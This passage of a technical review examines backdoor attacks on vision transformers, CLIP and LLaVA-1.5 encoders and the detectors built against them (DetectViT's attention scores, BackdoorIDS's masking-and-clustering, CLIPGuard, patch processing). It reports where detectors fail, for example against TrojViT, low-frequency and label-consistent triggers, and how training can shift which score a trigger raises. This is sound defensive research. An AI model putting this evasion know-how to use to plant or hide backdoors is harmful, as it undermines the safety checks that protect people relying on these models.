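In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed a detector, DetectViT, that compares the heads in each layer instead of averaging them. For every head, it takes the attention weights from the class token to the patches, leaves out the class token's weight on itself, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The result is a list of shares, written here as a for one head and b for another. The overlap between the two heads is the cosine similarity of their lists:

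overlap(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The overlap between two heads is 1 if they distribute their attention over the patches identically, and 0 if they attend to no patch in common. The detector averages the overlap over all pairs of heads in a layer, then takes the highest layer average as the image's overlap score.

The other score concerns how concentrated each head's attention is. The detector computes each head's entropy, which is lower the more concentrated its attention is:

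E = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

It then calculates the variance of E across the heads in each layer and again keeps the highest value. A high score means that, in at least one layer, some heads are much more concentrated than others.

An example with three heads and four patches shows how the scores behave. Each cell lists one head's shares for patches 1 to 4, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Case | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Overlap | Entropy variance |
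|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different regions | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Same patch | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uneven concentration | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| No focus at all | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

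In the first row, two heads have a dot product of 0.16 and each has a squared length of 0.52, so their overlap is 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31. All three heads have an entropy of 0.94, so the variance is zero. In the third row, the entropies are 1.39, 0.17 and 0.94.

The second row shows complete hijacking by a patch trigger on a small scale, and the third resembles partial hijacking by a blended trigger. In Huang and colleagues' example of a blended trigger, some heads spread their attention over nearly all the image patches, while others concentrate on the few where the trigger is most visible.

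The last row shows that the overlap score can't distinguish heads that spread their attention evenly over the whole picture from heads that all converge on a trigger. Both get a perfect score because it measures agreement between heads, not where they attend. The rescaling also hides how much attention the class token gives to itself. If the class token kept 90 percent of its attention and sent 10 percent to the trigger, the trigger's rescaled share would be 100 percent.

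Calling this "hijacking" requires more interpretation for blended triggers, because the attention weights can't separate the trigger from the photograph. The entropy variance shows that the heads differ unusually in how concentrated their attention is, but not that they attend to the trigger.

### How well do the two scores identify triggered images?

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks, each on a different model. They tested BadViT on DeiT-T with Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. They tested BadCLIP, the attack that makes CLIP answer "banana", with ImageNet, and BadVision, the blended attack on LLaVA-1.5, with captioned photographs. The fourth attack, from *TrojViT* (2022), changes the classification head, the last part of the model, which turns the representation into a label. They tested it on DeiT-S with Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

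In each test, 5 percent of the images carried the trigger. The detector flagged an image if either score was more than three standard deviations above its average on 128 ordinary photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent, for both scores together and for each alone.

| Attack | Trigger | Both scores | Overlap only | Entropy variance only |
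|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | one patch | 100 / 1.58 | 100 / 0.54 | 80.35 / 1.06 |
| TrojViT | several patches | 90.80 / 5.94 | 90.40 / 4.22 | 44.20 / 1.76 |
| BadCLIP | one patch | 100 / 0.17 | 100 / 0.02 | 89.52 / 0.16 |
| BadVision | blended | 96.00 / 3.00 | 0 / 0 | 96.00 / 3.00 |

The overlap score found every triggered image for BadViT and BadCLIP but none for BadVision, where only the entropy variance worked. We would expect this result from the distinction between complete and partial hijacking.

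The last column fits less well, because the entropy variance, meant for blended triggers, also flagged 80 percent of the BadViT images and 90 percent of the BadCLIP images. If all the heads gave nearly all their attention to the trigger, they would be about equally concentrated, and the variance would be low. The two scores may peak in different layers. Some heads may converge on the trigger earlier than others, which would raise the variance there before the overlap peaks deeper in the network. Heads can also agree on the most important patch but differ in how strongly they focus on it. In either case, blended triggers are not the only ones that capture heads unevenly.

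TrojViT shows that a successful attack does not always leave a clear mark on attention. All 500 triggered images produced the attacker's label, but the detector missed 46 of them. Both scores for those 46 images stayed within the range set by ordinary photographs.

In the TrojViT test, the detector flagged 454 triggered images and about 564 clean ones, so most of its alarms were false. For BadCLIP, the false positive rate of 0.17 percent amounts to only about 81 false alarms, but Huang and colleagues set the thresholds with seven different image collections, and this was the best result. With 128 food photographs instead of the iNaturalist pictures, the rate rose to 8.52 percent, or about 4,000 false alarms, though the detector still caught all the triggered images.

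The thresholds depend on the average and spread of the scores on clean images, and a threshold that suits one collection can be too low for another. So how much the heads overlap or differ in concentration depends partly on the kind of photograph, even without a trigger.

### Five more attacks, including a patch that behaves like a blend

Huang and colleagues added five attacks to test whether the scores work beyond these four cases. They ran BadEncoder and Drupe on a tiny ViT trained without labels, the label-consistent and low-frequency attacks on a small ViT, and an optimised blended trigger on CLIP.

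| Attack | Distinctive feature | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | poisons the encoder, not a classifier | 99.37 | 5.33 |
| Drupe | keeps triggered embeddings close to ordinary ones | 95.57 | 4.42 |
| Label-consistent | leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled | 94.00 | 6.52 |
| Low-frequency | places the trigger in the image's frequencies | 93.40 | 7.11 |
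| Optimised blend | covers the whole image with an optimised pattern | 99.08 | 0.64 |

Every other detector in the comparison did badly on at least one of these attacks. DetectViT wasn't always the most sensitive, though. Two detectors that measure how the predicted label changes when the image is altered caught all the low-frequency triggers, but they also raised more false alarms (11.32 and 17.05 percent).

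Drupe is the most informative of the five. The entropy variance caught almost all of its triggered images, even though its trigger is a patch, which should make the heads converge on it and raise the overlap score. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Drupe's training, which makes triggered images resemble ordinary ones inside the model and so reduces the overlap between heads. They saw the same switch from the overlap score to the entropy variance when they penalised overlap while training BadViT and BadCLIP.

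The shape of a trigger therefore does not reliably predict its effect on attention. "Complete" and "partial" describe patterns across the heads, and how the backdoor is trained can influence which pattern appears. Given these results, a single attention map, whether from one head or averaged over all of them, is also unlikely to reveal every kind of trigger.

### Heads overlap heavily on clean images too

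Huang and colleagues' measurements support only part of their premise that attention heads attend to different regions of a clean image and that a trigger destroys this diversity. They averaged the scores over all clean and all triggered images in each layer, and the table shows the highest average for each attack.

| Attack | Score | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | overlap | 0.840 | 1.000 |
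| TrojViT | overlap | 0.932 | 0.982 |
| BadCLIP | overlap | 0.878 | 0.998 |
| BadVision | entropy variance | 1.037 | 2.259 |

In the toy example, three heads that favoured different patches had an overlap of 0.31. An overlap of 0.84 to 0.93 on clean images means that the heads in at least one layer distribute their attention very similarly. Heads in other layers may be more diverse, because each figure comes from the layer with the highest overlap. Still, it is too simple to say that heads attend to separate regions on clean images and suddenly converge when the trigger appears. For TrojViT, the peak rose only from 0.932 to 0.982.

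Part of the overlap on clean images may have nothing to do with shared regions. Suppose the weights of two heads vary independently around their average, with a standard deviation of v times that average. With many patches, the cosine similarity of the heads is then about

1 / (1 + v²)

This gives 0.84 for v = 0.44 and 0.93 for v = 0.27. Two heads can therefore reach the clean values without focusing on the same region, as long as both spread their attention fairly evenly. Attention sinks could have the same effect if many heads share them. The average overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations.

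Earlier research on unpoisoned models also treated similar heads as normal, or at least common. *The Principle of Diversity* (2022) measured redundancy in ViTs by the cosine similarity of attention maps within a layer. *SHViT* (2024) compared the heads' outputs, which depend on value vectors as well as attention maps, and found many redundant heads in the later stages of a DeiT-S model. In a photograph from *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), every head of an unmodified DINOv2 attended at least partly to the same box behind some donuts. This is only one image, but it shows that an ordinary object can draw attention from every head.

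The heads also differ in concentration on clean images, although Huang and colleagues describe their concentration as comparable. Raising e to the power of a head's entropy gives the effective number of patches it attends to. In the LLaVA encoder, the clean variance of 1.037 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.02, so a head one standard deviation above the mean entropy spreads its attention over nearly eight times as many patches as a head one standard deviation below it. With the trigger, the ratio is about 20.

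These figures don't undermine the detector, which only requires triggered images to score higher than clean ones, but they make it risky to diagnose a trigger by eye. If all the heads of an unfamiliar model focus on one object, an observer would need to know how much the same heads overlap on ordinary images before concluding that the object is a trigger.

### How much attention does the trigger get?

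A trigger can produce an overlap of 0.998 without capturing all of the attention. Suppose every head in the banana model, which has 49 patches, gives the same share of its attention to the trigger. Each head spreads the rest over the other 48 patches in its own random pattern, with a standard deviation equal to the average weight. If the trigger's share is one half, the overlap is about 0.98. If it is three quarters, the overlap is about 0.998, the value for BadCLIP. The published peaks therefore fit both nearly total capture and a trigger that leaves a quarter of the attention to the rest of the photograph.

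The triggers in the three patch attacks are also unusually good at drawing attention. Yuan and colleagues optimised BadViT's trigger to do this, and *TrojViT* optimised its trigger both to draw attention and to produce the target label. Liang and colleagues also optimised their trigger, though not directly for attention. The strong convergence in these tests may therefore be due more to optimised triggers than to backdoors in general.

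TrojViT leaves the encoder unmodified, so its trigger captures attention in an ordinary encoder, as an adversarial patch does. The altered classification head then turns the encoder's output into the attacker's label. Detectors that examine the embedding largely failed on this attack. The team's earlier detector, which covers parts of the image and tracks the embedding, flagged only 5 percent of the triggered images. DetectViT found 90.8 percent of them because the trigger changed the attention. This shows that unusual attention can reveal a trigger, but not that poisoning caused the unusual attention. For BadViT and BadCLIP, testing whether poisoning caused it would require showing the same triggered images to the model before and after poisoning.

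*Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) directly measures the trigger's share of attention in clean and poisoned models. These models list the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as a person riding a horse. In the last layer of a model called OvSGTR, the trigger region received an average of 0.17 percent of the attention in the clean model and 7.7 percent in the poisoned one, measured over 1,000 images. That is a 45-fold increase, but more than 92 percent of the attention still went elsewhere.

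The result for a second model, RelationFormer, depended on the layer. In the last layer, the trigger's share of attention was slightly lower in the poisoned model than in the clean one (0.57 against 0.63 percent). In the layer before it, the share was much higher in the poisoned model (15.3 against 0.44 percent). Anyone who inspected only the last layer would have missed this increase. These weights run from queries about relations to image features, not from a class token to patches, so they can't be compared directly with DetectViT's. They show that a backdoor can greatly increase the attention on its trigger even when most of the attention still goes elsewhere.

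*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) used attention rollout to compare frames with and without a trigger in SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video. After ordinary poisoning with a patch trigger, the maps were almost identical, and the model did not acquire a reliable backdoor. A stronger attack, designed for this type of model, succeeded and produced a small bright peak exactly on the trigger. The maps therefore changed clearly only when the attack worked, unlike in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, where misaligned and blended triggers worked without an obvious change in the maps. However, the SAM2 maps come from a few example frames, and the two attacks trained the encoder differently, so the stronger training could have caused both the peak and the success.

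### Which heads and layers respond?

Huang and colleagues report that both scores tend to peak in the deeper layers, though they don't specify which ones. They take this as a sign that later layers represent backdoor features more prominently. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) found a similar pattern in CLIP by identifying which visual concepts individual heads captured with and without a simple patch trigger. The trigger made little difference in a clean model but drastically changed the concepts in a poisoned one, above all in deep layers. One head in layer 20 of the poisoned model and another in layer 23 captured entirely different concepts when the trigger was present.

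*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the embedding into contributions from individual attention heads and from the MLPs between the attention layers. Patch triggers mainly affected the heads, especially in the last layer, while triggers that covered the whole image mainly affected the MLPs in several late layers. Even in the last layer, some heads kept their usual roles, such as representing colour or location.

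This result qualifies the claim that a patch trigger captures nearly all heads. Both findings can be correct because He and colleagues measured what each head adds to the embedding, while Huang and colleagues measured where each head attends. A head that represents colour could attend to the trigger and pass on only the trigger's colour. If so, the convergence in the attention maps would overstate how many heads help produce the wrong output. The result for whole-image triggers also suggests that in some blended attacks the attention pattern may be only a side effect, even when it is unusual enough to reveal the attack.

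Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, traced the trigger through the layers without using attention weights. They gave poisoned models pairs of images that differed only in the trigger and recorded the difference in the model's internal state after each layer. They averaged these differences to get one vector per layer, then added that vector to the class token while the model processed a clean image. If the output switched to the attacker's label, the class token at that layer could carry the trigger's information.

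Adding the vector to the class token generally had no effect in the early layers. The success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. For SSBA, an attack whose faint trigger differs from image to image, the rise began around layer 5 or 6 of 12. In a poisoned DeiT-S, the vector for a simple patch trigger worked only in the last few layers, while the vector for WaNet, an attack with a barely visible trigger, started to work around the middle layers.

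When Karayalçin and colleagues added the patch trigger's vector to all the tokens instead of only the class token, it worked from the earliest layers. The information was therefore present near the input but had not yet reached the class token. They suggest that models can detect a subtle change spread over the image in each token separately, whereas detecting a visible trigger at a fixed position requires a mechanism that depends on position.

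For patch triggers, this late arrival fits the late peak in DetectViT's overlap score, which also concerns the class token. The timing matches less well for triggers spread over the whole image. WaNet and SSBA reach the class token earlier, but DetectViT's entropy variance for BadVision also peaks late. These results come from different attacks and models, and the class token may receive information about a trigger several layers before the heads differ most in how concentrated their attention is. A late peak in an attention score therefore doesn't show when the model first detected the trigger.

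## What happens when parts of the image are covered?

Attention restoration is a claim about how a poisoned model behaves as a triggered image is gradually covered. Covering parts of an image also affects unpoisoned models, and some of the changes look similar, so this section first describes how unpoisoned models respond.

### How ordinary models respond to missing patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and counted how many the models still classified correctly. With half of the 196 patches black, DeiT-S classified 70 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.1 percent for ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size. The larger DeiT-B classified 37 percent correctly with nine tenths of the image blacked out.

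They also measured how closely each model's final representation of a covered photograph correlated with its representation of the original. For the transformers, this representation is the class token after the last layer.

| Model | 25 percent covered | 50 percent covered | 75 percent covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 (transformer) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
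| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A ViT therefore still responds to a half-covered photograph much as it does to the original. If a trigger stops working when half the image is covered, the ViT can still recognise the picture, whereas a ResNet like this one could not.

Covering parts of an image can also shift attention towards the remaining content, even without a trigger. Naseer and colleagues applied the same random mask to every validation image and averaged DeiT-B's attention maps over the whole set. Early layers attended to all areas, including the blacked-out ones, while deeper layers attended mainly to what was still visible.

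CLIP loses more accuracy with some kinds of cover than with others. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 18 classes of military vehicle, with between 0 and 100 percent of each image covered in grey. The score was the average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by the accuracy on uncovered images, so a straight-line fall to zero would score 50 percent. CLIP's ViT-B/32, the type of encoder in the banana model, scored 75.0 percent when the grey area advanced from one side, 57.5 percent when it filled random squares of a grid, and 45.9 percent when it fell as thin streaks of "rain". A CLIP ResNet of similar size scored 72.2, 48.9 and 32.6 percent. The researchers ran each test once, and the better of these two models correctly named only about a third of the uncovered vehicles.

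The evidence also includes a few heat maps for the finer-grained ViT-B/16, made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. When rain covered 20 percent of the picture, the highlighting began to spread from the vehicle into the background. At 70 percent, most of it was off the vehicle. When the advancing grey area was used instead, the highlighting stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. So scattered cover can shift the highlighting in a heat map even when the CLIP model is unpoisoned.

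Training also affects how a model responds when part of an image is covered. *PoseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well image encoders represent an object's pose, found that DINOv2 lost the least performance when other things hid part of the object, while BEiT and ViTs trained on labels lost the most. So there is no single normal response to compare a poisoned model against.

### A black square still gives the model something to look at

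Experimenters usually cover a patch to find out what the model would do without it, but the model may respond to the visible shape of the black square itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches, a ResNet-50 increasingly classified images as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its wrong labels had little to do with the original subject.

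A ViT offers an alternative because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues cut the image into patches, added the position information, and then deleted the tokens of the patches they wanted to remove, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions. This avoided putting black patches in the input, and ViT-S's prediction either stayed the same or made sense for the visible parts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends discarding tokens for the same reason.

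Blacking out a patch and deleting it also affect attention differently. A blacked-out patch still has a key, so it receives some of the attention and can pass on its value vector. Deleting the patch removes both effects. If the patch had attention weight a and the other scores stay the same, deleting it multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − a). For example, deleting a trigger token that held 90 percent of the attention would make the other tokens' weights ten times larger in that layer.

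Blacking out pixels biased the same ViT-S less than it biased the ResNet, but more than dropping tokens did. The remaining bias can be serious. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 to find tumours in brain scans. Black patches pushed its answers towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still in view. A simple linear correction of the class scores reduced the bias, which suggests that much of it was a regular shift in the output. However, that correction doesn't repair the embedding, which is what BackdoorIDS examines.

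### How BackdoorIDS works

BackdoorIDS needs one image and the suspect encoder. It divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 cells, which don't have to match the model's patches. Each cell is 14 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and 2 pixels wide in a 32-pixel one. The method covers pixels instead of dropping tokens, so it also runs on convolutional networks.

It masks the cells one by one in random order, producing a sequence of images. The first is the original, the second has one cell masked, and so on. Huang and colleagues keep only the first three quarters of the sequence, about 192 images, because the embeddings of clean images also change a lot once very little of the image is visible. The encoder turns every image into an embedding.

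The detector then measures how much the embedding moves at the start. It takes the first five embeddings and averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over all pairs:

P = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), for i ≠ j

This average is called a density in the paper, but a larger P means the embeddings are further apart. Multiplying P by a factor s gives a radius. The default s is 5 for the smaller ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

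The last step groups the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links nearby points. An embedding is a core point if at least five embeddings, including itself, lie within the radius, and embeddings connected through core points form one cluster. Embeddings that drift slowly can therefore stay in one cluster even if they end far from where they began, but a jump longer than the radius breaks the connection. The result is "clean" if there is one cluster and "backdoor" if there are more.

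Suppose the first five embeddings of a triggered image are on average 0.0002 apart, and those of a clean image 0.002. With s = 50, the radii are 0.01 and 0.1. A later jump of 0.05 would split the triggered image's sequence but not the clean image's. The detector responds to the size of the jump relative to the early movement. A clean photograph could be flagged because its first few masked cells fell on empty sky, which would make the radius very small.

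How the detector handles outliers could also matter. It counts distinct cluster labels, and common implementations of DBSCAN give outliers their own label. Unless the detector excludes that label, a few outlying embeddings are enough to trigger a flag, even without a second cluster.

### How well it works

The table shows the results in percent. The last column is the share of all triggered images that the detector missed and that also produced the attacker's output.

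| Attack | Encoder | True positive rate | False positive rate | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78 | 17.38 | 4.53 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.75 | 19.18 | 7.59 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.08 | 28.38 | 6.92 |
| BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.84 | 25.76 | 4.12 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00 | 23.78 | 3.00 |

In every setting, BackdoorIDS caught more triggered images than the two detectors it was compared with, but it also flagged many clean images. On the banana model, it flagged about 2,400 triggered images and 12,200 clean ones, so about five out of six flagged images were clean. When flagged clean images count as errors, accuracy falls from 61.39 to 46.92 percent. The false alarms come partly from the default settings. A larger s lowered the false positive rate sharply and the true positive rate only a little, and using more than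 five embeddings in the first step could bring the false positive rate close to zero.

The Drupe result somewhat supports the idea that the jump marks the moment when a trigger fails. BackdoorIDS flagged 523 of the 632 triggered images. The trigger had worked on 89.51 percent of the flagged images but on only 48.98 percent of the missed ones. That means BackdoorIDS flagged about 90 percent of the images on which the trigger worked and 50 percent of those on which it didn't, compared with just under 20 percent of the clean images. Perhaps the trigger moved the embeddings of the images on which it didn't work, but not far enough to change the label.

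JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, affected detection differently across attacks. For BadEncoder, detection dipped slightly at a quality setting of 20, but attack success didn't rise, so the trigger had probably stopped working on the missed images. For the CLIP ViT, detection failed completely at quality settings below 40, which Huang and colleagues attribute to lost detail in the larger images. The trigger may still have worked at those settings, which would mean that a backdoor can control the output without producing a detectable jump, or compression may have disabled it, leaving no hijacking to detect.

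### When does the masking reach the trigger?

Huang and colleagues expect the trigger to fail when almost half of it is covered, which should happen somewhere in the middle of the sequence. Because the cells are masked in random order, each cell has an m/256 chance of being masked after m steps. On average, then, the masked share of the trigger equals the masked share of the image, whatever the trigger's size or shape.

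Single images can differ a lot from the average. The table compares three triggers, assuming the white square sits flush with the corner and the banana trigger exactly in the middle of a 224-pixel image. The last column is the standard deviation of the trigger's covered share when half the image is covered.

| Trigger | Cells it touches | Chance that the first four masked cells touch it | Standard deviation at half cover |
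|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, 32 by 32 pixels of 224 by 224 | 16 | 23 percent | 19 points |
| BadEncoder, 10 by 10 pixels of 32 by 32 | 25 | 34 percent | 10 points |
| BadVision, whole image | 256 | 100 percent | 0 |

The first four masked cells determine the radius. If masking them damages the trigger, the early embeddings spread out, the radius grows, and the later jump may no longer break the chain. The paper puts the probability of masking the trigger at this stage at only 0.019, or 5/256. This calculation assumes the trigger lies within a single cell, and it uses five masked cells although the first of the five images has none.

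For the banana trigger, the chance of contact is 1 − (240 × 239 × 238 × 237)/(256 × 255 × 254 × 253), or about 23 percent. Most of these contacts do little damage, because 12 of the 16 cells that the trigger touches overlap only its edges. The trigger completely covers the other four, which hold 77 percent of its area. The chance of losing one of those four so early is about 6 percent, so it is still reasonable to assume that the trigger usually survives the first few steps.

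The same geometry helps explain why the results changed when the researchers switched to an 8 by 8 grid. On the CLIP ViT, the true positive rate fell from 95.84 to 86.4 percent, and the false positive rate fell from 25.76 to 6.67 percent. The coarser grid splits the banana trigger equally among four cells. The chance of an early contact is still about 23 percent, but every contact now removes a quarter of the trigger. For BadEncoder, the true positive rate fell from 95.78 to 91.26 percent and the false positive rate from 17.38 to 12.74 percent.

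Another of their tests casts doubt on whether the trigger must be half covered before it fails. When they stopped masking at 50 percent of the image, the true positive rate on the CLIP ViT decreased only slightly. At that point, the trigger is more than half covered in only about half of the sequences, so the detector should have missed far more images if the trigger had to be half covered to fail. Either the trigger usually fails earlier, or the clustering responds to changes that occur while the trigger still works.

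The order of masking made little difference to the overall rates. Over ten random seeds, the true positive rate on the CLIP ViT ranged from 95.04 to 96.48 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points. That is about the variation expected from 2,500 images if chance in the masking order decided which ones escaped detection. The false positive rate varied by only 0.11 points, less than the 0.20 expected from chance alone, so some clean photographs are probably flagged in almost any order. This inference assumes that each image had its own random sequence.

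### Dropping and shuffling patches

Results from an earlier defence suggest that damaging an image affects patch triggers and blended triggers in opposite ways. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) either removed random patches of an image or shuffled all its patches, then checked whether the predicted label changed.

Removing patches weakened patch triggers most. On the two easier datasets, a poisoned ViT's accuracy on clean images dropped only slightly when almost half of the image was removed, while the attack success rate fell significantly when only a small part was. Shuffling patches disrupted the photograph, so accuracy on clean images fell sharply, but blended triggers kept working.

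The second result is good evidence that the trigger strongly influences the model's output. The blended trigger still produces its label after the photograph has been cut up and rearranged, so its effect doesn't depend on the photograph's layout or on the trigger's own layout. Doan and colleagues didn't measure attention weights, so the result isn't evidence about them.

Their detector repeats both operations several times per image. It raises an alarm if the label changes unusually often when patches are missing, or unusually rarely when they are shuffled. It sets the thresholds using a small set of clean images. The table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent, for a poisoned ViT. ReFool is a blended attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass.

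| Dataset | BadNets (patch) | ReFool (blended) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08 / 0.52 | 90.00 / 16.80 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 94.89 / 1.22 | 84.10 / 4.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.80 / 35.25 | 90.90 / 12.30 |

The paper reports that its method wrongly flags fewer than 3 percent of clean images on ViTs under the patch attack, but on Tiny ImageNet it flagged more than a third of them. Predictions on clean Tiny ImageNet images were also less stable when patches were missing, which makes a fragile trigger harder to distinguish from a difficult photograph.

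These results seem to conflict with BackdoorIDS, which relies on triggers surviving light masking. Repeated trials may explain part of the difference. If a trigger fits inside one cell, removing 10 percent of the cells destroys it in only a tenth of the trials. The trigger therefore survives the early part of most masking sequences, but over many trials the triggered image's label still changes more often than an easy clean image's. This doesn't explain triggers that fail after small damage almost every time, because they would also change BackdoorIDS's first five embeddings.

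### Covering one region at a time

CLIPGuard, a defence described in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), uses masking to find and remove the trigger. It masks one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. These measurements form a heat map of each cell's influence. A segmentation model then outlines objects and shapes in the most sensitive areas.

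It fills each outlined region with plausible background, then measures how far the embedding moves and how much the image's similarity to its top-scoring captions falls. If a weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold, it keeps the repainted version.

This masking strategy is the opposite of BackdoorIDS's, but the two are consistent. If a small trigger controls the embedding, covering the trigger should change the embedding a lot, while covering any other cell should change it little. On a CLIP ViT-B/16 that the researchers poisoned themselves, the defence reduced the BadCLIP success rate from 98.23 to 3.34 percent on STL-10, a set of ten object categories, and from 98.80 to 2.13 percent on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.60 to 81.67 percent on STL-10 and from 58.60 to 55.34 percent on the ImageNet subset.

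The results for blended triggers are harder to explain. Covering one cell leaves nearly all of such a trigger in place, so the heat map has no small region to highlight. Yet the attack success rate on STL-10 fell from 97.34 to 6.19 percent. Repainting may have erased or disrupted the pattern over a large area without locating the trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report accuracy and attack success, but not how often the repainted region was the trigger.

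Their figures also don't show whether triggered images got their correct labels back. An attack success rate of 3 percent means the model rarely gave the attacker's answer, but it may have given another wrong one.

### Does attention return to the photograph?

The evidence that the embedding changes suddenly is fairly strong for the attacks in the original BackdoorIDS tests, but the evidence about attention is much weaker. Huang and colleagues show the return of attention in example maps, while the detector and all its reported rates depend on embeddings.

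BackdoorIDS detected 95.78 percent of triggered images on ResNet-18, which has no self-attention, and 95.84 percent on CLIP's ViT. A sharp jump in the embedding therefore doesn't require a change in attention weights. It's also unclear whether a ResNet's embedding returns to the ordinary content, since covering half of a clean photograph left ResNet50's features almost uncorrelated with the originals. After the jump, the embedding could represent the mask instead.

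In a ViT, softmax could make attention change abruptly when part of the trigger is covered. If covering that part halved the trigger's score lead, the trigger could lose most of its attention, and the other tokens would gain whatever it lost. This makes restoration plausible, but it also means that some attention returns automatically whenever a trigger that held a lot of it disappears.

In the DetectViT paper, Huang and colleagues retested BackdoorIDS on nine attacks, this time all on transformers. The results are in percent.

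| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96.04 | 17.12 |
| BadVision | 96.00 | 15.96 |
| Drupe | 95.09 | 22.11 |
| BadCLIP | 93.24 | 16.88 |
| BadViT | 80.79 | 9.73 |
| Optimised blend | 44.96 | 12.78 |
| Label-consistent | 14.60 | 25.47 |
| TrojViT | 5.00 | 10.84 |
| Low-frequency | 0 | 26.00 |

In the last three rows, the detector flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that low-frequency triggers leave the embedding largely indistinguishable from that of a clean image. But if the embeddings behaved like clean ones, the detector should have flagged about 26 percent of the triggered images, as it did with clean images, and it flagged none. These triggers must have changed how the embedding responded to masking, in a direction the detector doesn't test for. The trigger might survive the whole masking sequence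 or fade gradually, or it might make the first five embeddings move more than usual, which would enlarge the radius.

They explain the TrojViT failure in the same way, because that attack alters only the classification head. But the embeddings can't be truly indistinguishable, since the head uses the encoder's output to produce the attacker's label every time. The trigger probably moves the embedding only a short distance, but in a direction to which the altered head is very sensitive. The patch-processing detector of Doan and colleagues, which monitors the label, detected 87.60 percent of the same triggered images, with a false positive rate of 21.44 percent.

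TrojViT is especially hard to reconcile with the account of restoration because its trigger does capture attention, as DetectViT's scores showed. An attack can therefore capture attention without causing a large jump in the embedding, and a large jump can also occur in a ResNet without captured attention.

### What would establish restoration?

The two papers by Huang and colleagues each contain half of the necessary experiment. BackdoorIDS tracks the embedding at each step of a masking sequence, while DetectViT measures the attention of every head, but only on uncovered images. Combining them would require recording the attention weights in every head and layer at each masking step, over thousands of images.

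The most useful comparison would be between a triggered photograph and the same photograph without the trigger, with the same cells masked in both. At each step, one could compute the cosine similarity between their attention weights. If restoration occurs, the similarity should start low, then rise suddenly to nearly 1 at the step where the embedding jumps. This test would also work for blended triggers, where no one can divide the attention on a patch between trigger and photograph.

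Experiments with patch triggers should separately report the share of attention on the trigger, the visible photograph and the blacked-out cells, because attention that leaves the trigger may move to those cells instead of returning to the content. Running the same images through the model from before poisoning would show how much of the change any ViT would produce. Masking equally large areas away from the trigger would show how much comes from losing pixels in general.

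Dropping tokens would avoid any effect of the cover itself, but it can't always remove a trigger gradually. The banana trigger fills exactly one of the 49 patches of CLIP's ViT-B/32, so dropping tokens removes either all of it or none. To test gradual removal on that model, one would have to cover the trigger in stages, repeat this with several colours, and check that the jump came at the same point each time.

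A separate check of the output should show that, after the jump, the model classifies the masked photograph correctly about as often as it does without a trigger. Timing also matters, because if the embedding jumped several steps before the attention weights moved, the return of attention could not have caused the jump.

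## Does the captured attention cause the wrong output?

A trigger might draw a lot of attention and also change the label, without the attention being the reason for the new label. The idea that triggers work by hijacking attention combines three claims:

- The trigger region causes the wrong output.
- It does so by drawing an unusually large share of the attention.
- A backdoor can't work without drawing that attention.

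Covering the trigger shows only whether that region of the image affects the output. To test whether attention causes the error, researchers have to change the attention while leaving the trigger in the image, or look for backdoors that work while attention stays normal.

### Does the trigger region cause the output?

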